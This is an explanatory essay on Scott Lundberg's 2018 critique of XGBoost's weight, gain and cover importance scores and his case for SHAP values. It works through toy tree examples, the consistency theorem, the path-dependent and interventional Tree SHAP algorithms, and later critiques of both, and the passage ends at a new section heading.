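# Scott Lundberg's "Interpretable Machine Learning with XGBoost" (2018) and the dispute over feature importance

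## The post and the three XGBoost scores it questioned

Scott Lundberg published "Interpretable Machine Learning with XGBoost" in April 2018 on Towards Data Science, a website written by and for people who work with data. The article concerns XGBoost, a widely used software library that makes predictions by adding up many small decision trees, and the scores it uses to rank a model's input variables, or features, by importance. Lundberg claimed that these scores contradict one another, and that a feature's score can fall when the model comes to depend on that feature more. He recommended replacing them with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features using a method he and his supervisor had adapted from game theory.

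Lundberg was then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, where Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin had written XGBoost. Data scientists were already using the library widely in machine learning competitions when Chen and Guestrin (2016) presented it in *XGBoost*. In his dissertation, *Explainable Machine Learning for Science and Medicine*, Lundberg (2019) traces his interest in explanation to problems in biology and medicine, including a system that warns anesthesiologists when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to drop during surgery. Such a warning is of limited use to a doctor who cannot see the reasons for it.

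Lundberg's post uses the example of a bank that wants accurate predictions of people's income and must also be able to explain them. XGBoost predicts accurately, but nobody can read through a thousand trees, so the importance scores seem like a way to explain the predictions. People had used the scores this way before. In *From black box to tax audit memo*, the tax lawyer pommedeterresautee recounts that he added feature importance to XGBoost himself, because the controllers and inspectors he dealt with at Deloitte would not accept that an accounting entry was suspicious just because the model had flagged it.

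### Trees, splits and boosting

A decision tree is a sequence of questions about one case. Each question, called a split, tests a single feature (is this person older than 40?) and sends the case down one of two branches, each leading to another split or to a leaf, where the sequence ends. In XGBoost, every leaf holds a number, so trees can be combined by addition. The model's output for a person is the sum of the numbers in the leaves that person reaches, one leaf per tree. For a yes-or-no outcome, that sum is in log odds, which a standard formula converts to a probability.

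Boosting is the way XGBoost builds this collection, or ensemble. It adds one tree at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors that the earlier trees have left. Within a tree it proceeds greedily, splitting a leaf wherever the split most reduces the training loss, the measure of how badly the model fits the data it learns from. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* derives the reduction, or gain, of one split from a score *S* for each group of training examples:

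$$S = \frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{S_{\text{left}} + S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{before}}}{2} - \gamma$$

For each group of examples, *G* is the sum of the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the current predictions, and *H* is the sum of the second derivatives. The formula compares the two groups created by the split with the single group they formed before it. To penalize complexity, the constant λ shrinks the values in the leaves, and the constant γ subtracts a fixed amount for the extra leaf.

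In an invented example, four people earn $20,000, $30,000, $70,000 and $80,000, and the model so far predicts $50,000 for all of them. The two low earners have no degree and are 30 and 50 years old. The two high earners have degrees and are 35 and 55. With incomes in thousands of dollars, the squared errors add up to 2,600. Splitting on the degree puts the low earners in a leaf that predicts 25 and the high earners in a leaf that predicts 75, which reduces the total to 100. With both penalties at zero, *G* is 100 in one leaf and −100 in the other, *H* is 4 in each, and the formula gives a gain of 2,500, equal to the drop in squared error. The best split on age would have gained only 1,200, so the tree splits on the degree first. A split on age then separates the two people in each leaf, for a gain of 50 each time.

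### Weight, gain and cover

XGBoost can score a feature from such splits in three basic ways. Weight is the number of times the trees split on the feature. Gain is the reduction in training error from those splits. Cover is the number of training examples that pass through them.

Gain and cover can be either summed or averaged over a feature's splits, and the XGBoost packages for different programming languages differ on this. In Python, according to XGBoost's *Python API Reference* for version 0.80, "gain" and "cover" are averages per split, "total_gain" and "total_cover" are the sums, and weight is the default score. For the R package, XGBoost's *Feature importance* defines gain as the total over a feature's splits, expressed as a percentage of the total for all features. In R, weight is called frequency and is also a percentage.

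The tree for the four earners is enough to set these scores against one another:

| Score | Degree | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 |
| Average gain per split | 2,500 | 50 |
| Total gain | 2,500 | 100 |
| Average cover per split | 4 | 2 |
| Total cover | 4 | 4 |

Age is twice as important as the degree by weight, but the degree is fifty times as important as age by average gain and twenty-five times as important by total gain. The degree also has the higher average cover, and the two features tie on total cover. Both versions of gain rank the degree first in this tree, but they can disagree in a large ensemble. For example, a feature with a hundred splits that gain 10 each has a total gain of 1,000, which is more than that of a feature with a single split that gains 500, but its average gain is one-fiftieth as large.

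XGBoost's guide for R users, *Understand your dataset with XGBoost*, connects cover with the second derivative of the loss, the quantity behind *H* above. With squared error, every example has the same second derivative, so cover just counts the examples. With the logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, an example to which the model currently gives probability *p* counts as *p*(1 − *p*). Someone at 50 percent counts as 0.25, and someone at 99 percent as about 0.01. A high cover in such a model therefore means that the feature's splits handle many people whose predicted probability was still near 50 percent when XGBoost grew the tree.

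Williams (2020), who found the post while trying to understand a customer churn model, relays Lundberg's definitions in *Feature Importance*. Gain is the average reduction in training loss when a feature is used to split, as in Python. Cover is the number of splits weighted by the training points that go through them, which sounds like a total, whereas Python uses an average. This easily overlooked difference determines whether the degree scores higher than age or ties with it in the toy tree.

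### The census model and its rankings

Lundberg used a well-known machine learning dataset to stand in for the bank's customers. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) holds 48,842 records that Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 US census, with 14 features such as age, education, occupation, marital status and capital gains (profits from selling assets, unrelated to the gain of a split). The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset* reports that about 24 percent do, and that the standard training file, which the post uses for its example, has 32,561 people.

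The code is in *Census income classification with XGBoost*, a notebook that accompanies Lundberg's SHAP software. The notebook sets aside a fifth of the 32,561 people for testing and trains on the rest with a learning rate of 0.01. Each tree therefore contributes only a hundredth of its computed correction, so the model needs many trees. Training stops after twenty rounds in a row without improvement on the test group, which happens at iteration 1,019. By then, the log loss on the test group has fallen from 0.547 to 0.279. Log loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the outcomes, and lower is better.

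The notebook then draws three bar charts from the same model, one each for weight, cover and gain. Lundberg comments above them that "they all contradict each other". A bank that used the weight chart to explain its model would give a different account from a bank that used the gain chart, even though the model and its predictions were the same.

Another XGBoost model of the same census data shows where such contradictions come from. *Explaining Tree Models with Path-Dependent Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a tutorial for the open-source explanation library Alibi, trains it on 30,000 of the records, and the model classifies about 87 percent of the test cases correctly. Every numerical feature ranks above every categorical one by weight, because a tree can split on age at 25, again at 40 and again at 60, while a feature with two values, such as sex, has nothing left to separate once a branch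 has split on it. Marital status accounts for only 151 splits, yet it ranks first by both total and average gain. Age has a large total gain because of its many splits, but on average they may contribute less than splits on capital gains.

Weight therefore partly reflects how many distinct values a feature has. This is a fair reason to distrust it, and the R guide advises against using split frequency "unless you know why you want to use it". Gain and cover can also rank features differently. In the guide's example, a model of 84 arthritis patients, sex has a larger share of the total gain than a marker for patients aged around thirty (4.9 percent against 1.6) but a smaller share of the cover (4.5 percent against 8.0).

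### Why the disagreement settles nothing by itself

Three conflicting rankings cannot all be the true order of importance, but their disagreement does not show that any particular one is wrong, much less that a fourth method is right. Each score is correct about the thing it counts. In the tree for the four earners, two of the three splits use age, and the degree accounts for 2,500 of the 2,600 points of error that the tree removes. The problem arises when someone reads each of these numbers as "importance" without defining importance. Agreement among the charts would not have shown that they were right either, since three scores computed from the same splits could easily share a fault.

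The R guide directs readers to the gain column, and pommedeterresautee tells auditors to start with gain and treat frequency and cover as supporting evidence. Gain is appealing because XGBoost chooses its splits to reduce error, but a quantity that is right for growing a tree can still poorly describe how the finished model depends on its inputs. Checking this requires a criterion independent of the scores being tested, preferably one that can be applied to a model so small that nobody disputes which feature matters more.

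The notebook goes straight from the contradiction to SHAP values. There the contradiction itself "motivates" SHAP values because they are guaranteed to be consistent, meaning that a feature's score never falls when the model is changed to rely on it more. The charts show only that there is a choice to make, so the case for choosing SHAP depends on that guarantee.

Lundberg had set out the requirements before he wrote the post, in papers with his doctoral supervisor, Su-In Lee. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP values for any kind of model. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, a workshop paper by Lundberg and Lee from June 2017, first made the argument about trees. It compared two tiny trees and found that the standard scores gave a feature less credit in the tree where it had more influence. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution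 for Tree Ensembles*, a February 2018 preprint by Lundberg, Erion and Lee, expanded the argument and reported that XGBoost and a rival library, LightGBM, had both included their fast algorithm for computing SHAP values of trees. Two months later, the post presented the argument to people who used the scores.

The papers do not fully match the post. Both define gain as a total over a feature's splits. The workshop paper describes this as the default in XGBoost, which is true of the R package but not the Python one, where the default was weight and "gain" meant an average. A proof that total gain is flawed does not necessarily apply to average gain. The mismatch is larger for cover, which neither paper treats as an importance score. In both, the word refers only to the number of samples that reach a point in a tree, which the SHAP algorithm needs. The papers' worked examples therefore bear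 directly on weight and total gain, while the post also criticized cover.

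## Lundberg's case for consistency and accuracy

Lundberg judged attributions, the credit a method gives to each feature, by two requirements. The first is consistency, which means that a feature's attribution must not fall when the model relies more on that feature. The second is accuracy, which means that the attributions must add up to the total they explain. That total can be all the error a model removes or a single prediction. For a single prediction, the requirement is called local accuracy.

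Neither requirement is very useful alone. A method that gave every feature a score of 7 in every model would be consistent, because no score would ever fall. A method would be accurate even if it gave the model's total importance to whichever feature came first alphabetically.

People read an importance chart by comparing its bars, and Lundberg and colleagues argue in the 2018 preprint that inconsistency makes this unreliable. If a score can fall as a feature's influence grows, the longer of two bars may belong to the feature with less influence. Consistency strictly concerns one feature in two models, whereas a chart compares two features in one model. Lundberg's example shows that both comparisons can fail.

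### Fever and Cough

The example has two yes-or-no features, Fever and Cough, and two small tree models. Model A outputs 80 if a patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B does the same but adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough.

| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 90 |

Each of the four combinations has the same number of training examples, and each model predicts every example exactly. Model A splits on Fever first and then on Cough, while Model B splits on Cough first because that split reduces its error more. Cough clearly matters more in B than in A, and within B it matters more than Fever.

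Total gain gives the opposite result. Without any features, the best guess in Model A is the average output, 20, and the mean squared error is 1,200. Splitting on Fever produces two groups with averages of 0 and 40 and lowers the error to 800, so Fever's gain is 400. The Cough splits then remove the remaining 800. In Model B, the average is 25 and the error starts at 1,425. Splitting on Cough produces averages of 0 and 50 and lowers the error to 800, so Cough's gain is 625. The Fever splits remove the remaining 800. From Model A to Model B, Cough's total gain falls from 800 to 625, while Fever's doubles from 400 to 800.

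Total gain satisfies accuracy here, since the two features' scores add up to 1,200 in A and 1,425 in B. Split count has no such total to match, and it also fails consistency. Each tree splits once on its first feature and twice on its second, so Cough's count falls from 2 in A to 1 in B.

The preprint also tests a method for explaining single predictions, which Ando Saabas described in a 2014 blog post. The method follows one person's path down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average output. For a patient with both symptoms, the average in Model A goes from 20 to 40 at the Fever split and then to 80 at the Cough split, so Fever gets 20 and Cough gets 40. In Model B, the average goes from 25 to 50 at the Cough split and then to 90 at the Fever split, so Cough gets 25 and Fever gets 40. These credits also add up correctly, to 60 in Model A and 65 in Model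 B, but Cough's credit falls from 40 to 25.

All three methods go wrong because the features swapped positions in the tree. When an output depends on two symptoms together, most of the jump comes at whichever split the tree makes second. If Model B had kept Fever at the top, Cough's total gain would have been 1,025, up from 800 in Model A. Even within Model A, where the two symptoms are interchangeable, total gain gives one of them twice as much credit as the other. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) later described the Saabas method as strongly biased by a feature's depth in the tree. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) also calls gain, split count and the Saabas method inconsistent.

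### Pruning, average gain and cover

The example depends on a split in each tree that looks useless. In Model A, the tree splits on Cough even among patients without a fever, whose output is 0 either way. Model B has a similar split on Fever. According to a footnote in the preprint, the trees kept these splits because the true values were slightly different from zero, though the figure rounds them.

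Neither paper works out what happens if the useless splits are pruned, or what average gain does, but both follow from the same numbers. Cough's scores in Models A and B are:

| Score for Cough | Useless splits kept | Useless splits pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 800, then 625 | 800, then 625 |
| Average gain | 400, then 625 | 800, then 625 |
| Split count | 2, then 1 | 1, then 1 |

Total gain is inconsistent whether or not the useless splits are kept. Split count fails only if they are kept, and average gain, the version in XGBoost's Python package, fails only if they are removed. Both scores are still inconsistent, because consistency must hold for every model and one failure is enough to violate it. But the published trees, as drawn, are not evidence against the "gain" that a Python user would have seen.

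The papers do not give cover values for these trees. With one patient for each combination of symptoms, average cover is 4 for a feature at the top of the tree and 2 for a feature below it. Cough therefore rises from 2 to 4 between Model A and Model B, so cover appears to pass the consistency test. But the score depends only on the position of the split, not on the effect Cough has.

A further change to Model B shows that average cover is inconsistent. If the bonus for Cough rises from 10 to 20 and the model also adds 30 for Fever, Cough contributes 10 more than before in every case. But Fever becomes the better first split, with a gain of 1,225 against 900 for Cough, so Cough moves down the tree and its average cover falls from 4 to 2. Its total cover stays at 4 despite the larger contribution.

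### Averaging over the orders

If the trouble comes from crediting features in one particular order, an obvious remedy is to try every order and take the average. The Shapley value does this. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among members whose contributions depend on who else has already joined. For the features of a model, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

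Here *N* is the set of all *M* features, and *S* is a set of features that does not include feature *i*. For person *x*, *f*ₓ(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is how much the expected output changes when feature *i* also becomes known, and the fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

For a patient with both symptoms, Model A's expected output is 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when either one is known, and 80 when both are. In Model B the expected output is 25 at the start, 45 knowing only the fever, 50 knowing only the cough, and 90 knowing both. With two features there are only two orders to average:

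| Order of learning | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then Cough | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Cough, then Fever | 40 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

The table also includes the Saabas credits. Model A's come from the row where Fever comes first (20 for Fever, 40 for Cough), and Model B's come from the row where Cough comes first (40 for Fever, 25 for Cough). Within either row, Cough's credit rises by 5 from Model A to Model B. It fell under the Saabas method only because the two models' credits come from different rows. The SHAP values give the interchangeable symptoms equal credit in Model A and give Cough the extra 5 in Model B. They add up to 60 for Model A and 65 for Model B, which is the difference between each model's prediction for this patient and its average output.

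*Understanding Tree SHAP for Simple Models*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, can be used to check the figures for Model A. It explains a tree that outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.25, and the remaining 0.75 is split equally between the two features, so each gets 0.375. Multiplying 0.375 by 80 gives 30 for each feature.

Lundberg ranked features across a whole dataset by averaging the absolute values of their SHAP values. In Model A, Cough's SHAP value is 30 for a patient with both symptoms, 10 for one with only a cough, −30 for one with only a fever and −10 for one with neither, so its mean |SHAP| is 20. In Model B, the corresponding values are 35, 15, −35 and −15, for a mean of 25. Fever's mean is 20 in both models, so Cough correctly ranks higher in Model B.

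Permutation importance also passes. It measures how much shuffling one feature's values among the patients increases a model's error. Shuffling Cough gives half the patients the wrong value, on average. In Model A, a wrong value changes the prediction only for patients with a fever, by 80, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1,600. In Model B, it changes the prediction by 90 for patients with a fever and by 10 for the others, so the error rises to 2,050. Fever scores 1,600 in both models. The preprint accordingly counts permutation methods as consistent.

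Consistency is therefore a reason to abandon total gain, but it is not enough by itself to justify choosing SHAP. Permutation importance is not accurate. Its two scores for Model A add up to 3,200, but the two features reduce the error by only 1,200. It also scores features across a whole dataset, so it cannot explain an individual patient's result.

Averaging over orders would fix gain too. Cough's share of the error reduction would then be 600 in Model A and 825 in Model B, Fever's would be 600 in both, and the shares would still add up to 1,200 and 1,425. In their 2017 workshop paper, Lundberg and Lee listed a fast algorithm for this as future work. They had an algorithm for individual predictions, and the post recommended averaging its results.

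### The uniqueness theorem

Two small trees can show that a method is inconsistent, but they cannot show that a method is consistent everywhere. For that Lundberg relied on a theorem from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It applies to additive methods, which explain a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. Within that class, the theorem requires three properties:

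- Local accuracy, so that the base value and the attributions add up to the model's output.
- Missingness, so that a feature absent from the input gets no credit.
- Consistency, in the following form. Take two models *f* and *f*′. If learning feature *i* changes the output of *f*′ by at least as much as it changes the output of *f*, whatever else is already known, then the feature's attribution in *f*′ is at least as large as in *f*.

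In symbols, consistency requires that

$$f'_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f'_x(S) \ge f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S) \ \text{ for every } S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_i(f',x) \ge \phi_i(f,x)$$

The Cough example meets the condition on the left. For the patient with both symptoms, learning of the cough before the fever adds 20 to the prediction in Model A and 25 in Model B. Learning of it after the fever adds 40 in Model A and 45 in Model B. A consistent method must therefore give Cough at least as much credit in Model B as in Model A, but the Saabas method gives it less.

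The theorem states that exactly one additive method has all three properties, and that its attributions are the Shapley values. Most of the mathematics was decades old. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young proved that only the Shapley value satisfies a similar set of conditions, including that members who contribute identically receive equal shares. Lundberg and Lee argue that this condition is redundant in their setting, and add missingness to extend the result to model explanations.

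The theorem holds only for a fixed rule about what a model outputs when some features are unknown. SHAP values use the conditional expectation, which is the average output among cases that share the known features. A different rule would produce different Shapley values. The theorem also applies only to single predictions, so it does not cover mean |SHAP|. Within those limits, it is a strong argument against the Saabas method, which Lundberg and colleagues say satisfies local accuracy and missingness but not consistency.

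### Tree SHAP

Computing Shapley values directly takes a long time because the formula runs over every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each feature added. The preprint first describes a slow method for trees. For each set, it walks down the tree and follows the person's own branch at any split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. For example, if only Cough is known in Model A, the method weights both branches of the Fever split equally, reaches leaves of 0 and 80, and returns 40.

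For a model with *M* features and *T* trees, each with at most *L* leaves, the time this takes grows as O(*TL*2^*M*). Tree SHAP reduces it to O(*TLD*²), where *D* is the maximum depth of a tree. With 100 features and a maximum depth of 10, 2^*M* is about 10³⁰ and *D*² is 100.

Tree SHAP saves time by handling all the sets in a single pass. As it descends a tree, it tracks what proportion of the sets would flow down each branch. It must track each set size separately, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size. If a path splits on the same feature twice, the algorithm undoes its earlier update before making the new one. At each leaf, it calculates the credit for the features on the path, of which there are at most *D*. The same method works for an ensemble, because the SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' SHAP values.

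Lundberg and colleagues report that Tree SHAP explains one prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. This speed mattered as much for the post's purpose as the theorem did, because the built-in scores take almost no extra computation once a model is trained, and few people would have replaced them with a method too slow to finish.

### The preprint's experiments

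In the preprint, the researchers also tested whether SHAP values match how people would assign credit. They showed Model A's tree to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and described the output as the risk of a disease. The participants were not chosen for any knowledge of machine learning. The researchers told them that the risk for a person with both symptoms had risen from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between Fever and Cough as they saw fit. The most common answer was an equal division, as in SHAP. Fewer people gave more to Fever, the first split, and fewer still gave more to Cough, as the Saabas method does.

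This is fairly weak support because the two symptoms play identical roles in Model A, so any method that treats interchangeable features the same way would divide the points equally. Model B would have been a better test because participants would have had to decide how much extra credit Cough deserved.

Another experiment used tweets about airlines, each labeled from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. The researchers trained an XGBoost model of 50 trees on 11,712 tweets, with 1,686 words as features, and explained its predictions for 2,928 others. They used each attribution method to identify the feature that had lowered a tweet's score most, replaced that feature's value with the value from a random training tweet, and ran the model again. If the method had identified the right feature, the score should rise. Across all the test tweets, replacing the features identified with SHAP values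 produced the largest total increase.

The comparison with the global scores favors SHAP, because a global score has only one top feature for the entire dataset, while SHAP can have a different one for each tweet. The top word was "thank" for both gain and permutation importance, and "to" for split count. The absence of "thank" can make a tweet look more negative. SHAP's lead over the Saabas method is more informative, because the top word under Saabas can also differ between tweets. But the test may still favor SHAP, because it replaces a feature with a random value to mimic not knowing the feature, which is close to how SHAP defines a feature's effect.

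The researchers also grouped people by their attributions, so that each group's predictions had similar reasons. They did this for 2,000 people in the census data and for a model that predicts cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease from gene activity. In both cases, groups based on SHAP values explained more of the variation in the model's output than groups based on Saabas values. None of these experiments measures whether someone reading a chart of SHAP values understands a model better.

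### Back to the census model

With Tree SHAP, explaining the census model's predictions for everyone in the dataset takes a minute or two, according to SHAP's notebook. The simplest result is a bar chart of mean |SHAP|, which could replace the three contradictory charts. Each bar shows how far a feature moves a person's prediction on average, in log odds. By this measure, relationship (a person's role in the household, such as husband, wife or own child) has more total impact than capital gains.

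Because each bar shows an average, a feature that moves every prediction by 0.2 gets the same bar as one that moves the predictions for 5 people in 100 by 4 and doesn't change the rest. The notebook therefore also includes a plot with a row for each feature and, in each row, a dot for each person. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its color shows whether the person's value for the feature is high or low. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values.

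In this plot, age shifts everyone's prediction by a modest amount. Capital gains shift only a few people's predictions, but for those people they matter more than age. A bank explaining a prediction to a customer with large investment profits would need to know that, and couldn't learn it from a single number per feature.

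## Whether SHAP meets the same two requirements

Lundberg rejected total gain because Cough's score fell from one small tree to another when it should have risen. Similar pairs of models exist for the scores he recommended. Whether these pairs count against SHAP depends partly on the score, because the uniqueness theorem does not cover mean |SHAP|, and partly on how the software estimates a model's output when some features are unknown.

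### What it means to rely more on a feature

In the 2018 preprint, Lundberg and colleagues informally describe consistency in terms of a feature's impact on the model, but their formal definition compares signed contributions. If a feature used to lower someone's prediction by 3 and now lowers it by 5, its impact has grown in the everyday sense, but its signed contribution has fallen from -3 to -5.

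Two invented models show why this matters. Each has two yes-or-no features, and the four combinations are equally common. The last two columns give the SHAP value of the first feature.

| First feature | Second feature | Model P | Model Q | SHAP in P | SHAP in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 12 | 12 | 4.5 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 | −4.5 | −4 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 4 | −1.5 | 0 |

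When the second feature is absent, adding the first lowers the output by 12 in both models. When the second feature is present, adding the first doesn't change the output in Model P but raises it by 4 in Model Q. The first feature therefore has more influence in Model Q. Its permutation importance is higher there (40 versus 36), but its mean |SHAP| is lower (2 versus 3).

This does not contradict the theorem. For people without the first feature, learning that it is absent never adds more to the expected output in Q than in P, so consistency requires that their SHAP values not rise from P to Q. For people with the feature, it requires that their values not fall. All four values meet these requirements, but they also move toward zero.

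The second row shows how this happens. In Model Q, learning that the first feature is absent raises the expected output from 4 to 6 if nothing else is known, but lowers it from 2 to 0 if the second feature is already known. SHAP averages these changes over the orders and gets 0, so taking the absolute value afterward still gives 0.

A defender of mean |SHAP| could answer that permutation importance is the misleading score, because Model Q does not rely more on its features than Model P does. Model Q's outputs have a variance of 24, against 27 for Model P. Since the two features are interchangeable, any method that divides the variance fairly must give each feature half, which is 13.5 in Model P and only 12 in Model Q.

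The answer works for these two models but not in general. If Model Q outputs 10 instead of 4 when both features are present, the variance rises to 30.75, each feature's share rises to about 15.4, and permutation importance rises to 61. Mean |SHAP| is 2.75, still lower than in Model P. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues write that averaging local explanations gives a global measure that "does not suffer from the inconsistencies of the classic Gain method". That claim is too strong, but the failure does require a feature whose effect changes direction. If the features are independent and each pushes the output only one way, mean |SHAP| cannot fall when a feature's effect grows everywhere.

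The zero in the second row also illustrates an objection from researchers who define explanations by logic. That person's output would be 4 if the first feature were present, so nobody can be certain of the output without knowing both features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction without superfluous conditions. It proves that irrelevant features can receive larger Shapley values than relevant ones. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proposes scores built from such rules, though the number of rules can grow exponentially. These scores concern what would guarantee a prediction, whereas SHAP measures how far each feature moves it on average. The objection is therefore strongest when someone takes a SHAP value of zero as proof that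 a feature made no difference.

### Trees that make the same predictions

Tree SHAP has a separate problem that affects even single predictions. The 2018 algorithm, now called path-dependent Tree SHAP, only approximates the conditional expectations in SHAP's definition. When it follows both branches of a split, it weights them only by training counts, even if the known features make one branch much more likely. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the error to an implicit assumption that the feature at each split is independent of the others.

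The error does not show in the original Fever and Cough example because its four combinations are equally common. In an invented dataset where the symptoms tend to occur together, four patients have both, four have neither, one has only a fever and one has only a cough. The model outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and a tree can compute this by splitting on either symptom first.

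For a patient with both symptoms, the expected outputs and SHAP values are:

| | True averages | Fever-first tree | Cough-first tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Only the fever known | 64 | 64 | 40 |
| Only the cough known | 64 | 40 | 64 |
| Both known | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| SHAP value of Fever | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| SHAP value of Cough | 24 | 12 | 36 |

Four of the five patients with a cough also have a fever, so the average output among them is 64. The Fever-first tree gives 40 because the algorithm weights the top split by the proportion of all ten patients who have a fever, which is half, rather than the proportion among those with a cough. The credits still add up to 48 in both trees, so the method is accurate. But it gives one symptom three times as much credit as the other even though the two play identical roles, and the layout of the tree determines which symptom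 gets more.

SHAP also fails the consistency requirement, at least as a user would understand it. If someone replaces the Cough-first tree with a Fever-first tree that also adds 10 for a cough, the model relies more on Cough, but Cough's SHAP value falls from 36 to 15.5. This happens because the features have swapped positions, which is also why total gain failed in the original example.

The theorem formally holds here as well. In the old tree's estimates, learning of the cough adds 32 or 40, depending on whether the fever is already known. In the new tree's estimates, it adds 13 or 18. The guarantee therefore applies to estimates that depend on the tree's structure, not to the function the tree computes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists consistency as a property that Tree SHAP has and gain lacks. For the path-dependent version, this is correct only in that narrow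 sense.

Training does not rule out such pairs, even though XGBoost chooses its splits by gain. With only the extra 10 for a cough, XGBoost would split on Cough first. But if the new model also adds 20 for a fever, Fever becomes the better first split, and Cough still gets 15.5.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) answers the same objection with two trees that compute the same function and that a training algorithm would be almost equally likely to choose. For at least 27 percent of the data, path-dependent Tree SHAP ranks the two features in opposite orders for the two trees. More data would not help, because the trees' estimates do not approach the true conditional averages as the dataset grows. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) presents two trees that make identical predictions but give the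 same feature SHAP values of opposite sign.

### Filling in the unknown features from background data

The best reply to these examples is a later version of the algorithm, now called interventional Tree SHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues added in *Explainable AI for Trees*. It fills in unknown features with values from a set of real cases, called the background data. It compares the person whose prediction is being explained with one background person at a time, follows the tree for mixtures of their feature values, and averages the resulting credits.

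With the ten patients as background data, SHAP compares a patient who has both symptoms with each of the ten and averages the results. Fever and Cough get 40 each in the comparisons with the four patients who have neither symptom, and nothing in the comparisons with the four who have both. Cough gets all 80 in the comparison with the fever-only patient, and Fever gets all 80 in the comparison with the cough-only patient. The averages are 24 and 24, whichever symptom the tree splits on first. Adding 10 for a cough raises Cough's value to 29 and leaves Fever's at 24, as consistency would suggest.

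The drawback is that some of the mixtures are unrealistic. When the algorithm keeps this patient's fever and draws a cough value from the background data, half the draws are "no cough", although only one in five patients with a fever lacks a cough. In other datasets the mixtures can be impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing only the third feature almost always produces a case that could not exist. The model was never trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but those outputs still affect the explanation.

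Model builders can also exploit this to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 attack by Slack and others on KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any kind of model. The attackers built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

Using the true conditional averages would avoid impossible cases and also give 24 and 24 in the example, but it can credit features that the model never uses. Suppose the model outputs 80 for every patient with a fever and ignores coughs. For a patient with both symptoms, the ten patients' data would give Fever 28 and Cough 12, because a cough makes a fever more likely. Someone who wants to know what the model computes would see this as an error, but someone auditing a lender for discrimination might welcome it because it can expose a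 feature that stands in for race.

The credits also depend on which columns are in the data. Kumar and colleagues derive formulas for the credits when a dataset contains the same feature twice. If the hospital records every cough in two columns, the formulas raise Fever's credit in Model A from 30 to 33.3 for the original, evenly spread patients and give each copy of Cough 13.3, although the patients and predictions are unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a catch-22, and these examples support them. But the interventional version at least removes the dependence on tree layout, and its attributions are easier to defend for someone explaining a model rather than the population behind it.

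### What XGBoost and SHAP compute now

XGBoost's built-in SHAP values are still path-dependent. Version 3.3.0 (XGBoost, 2026) replaced the code that computes them with the algorithm from *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026). To find a feature's SHAP value, the algorithm assumes that each of the other features is known with some probability *p*, calculates the feature's expected contribution, and averages it over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. In the Fever-first tree above, learning of the cough adds 8 if the fever is unknown and 16 if it is known, so the expected contribution is 8 + 8*p*. This averages to 12, the same SHAP value as before.

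In practice the new algorithm needs only eight values of *p*, even for deep trees. On 12 benchmark models it ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the old one on ordinary processors. It also reduces rounding errors, but its results still depend on tree layout. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that path-dependent values can differ for equivalent trees, but say the path-dependent method is the most widely used version because it is efficient.

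The separate SHAP package offers both versions. According to its documentation, since version 0.47 it has defaulted to the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. The documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 background cases, and the running time grows in proportion to their number. If the user passes in only an XGBoost model, the package gets the path-dependent values from XGBoost.

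### Dividing up the error of the whole model

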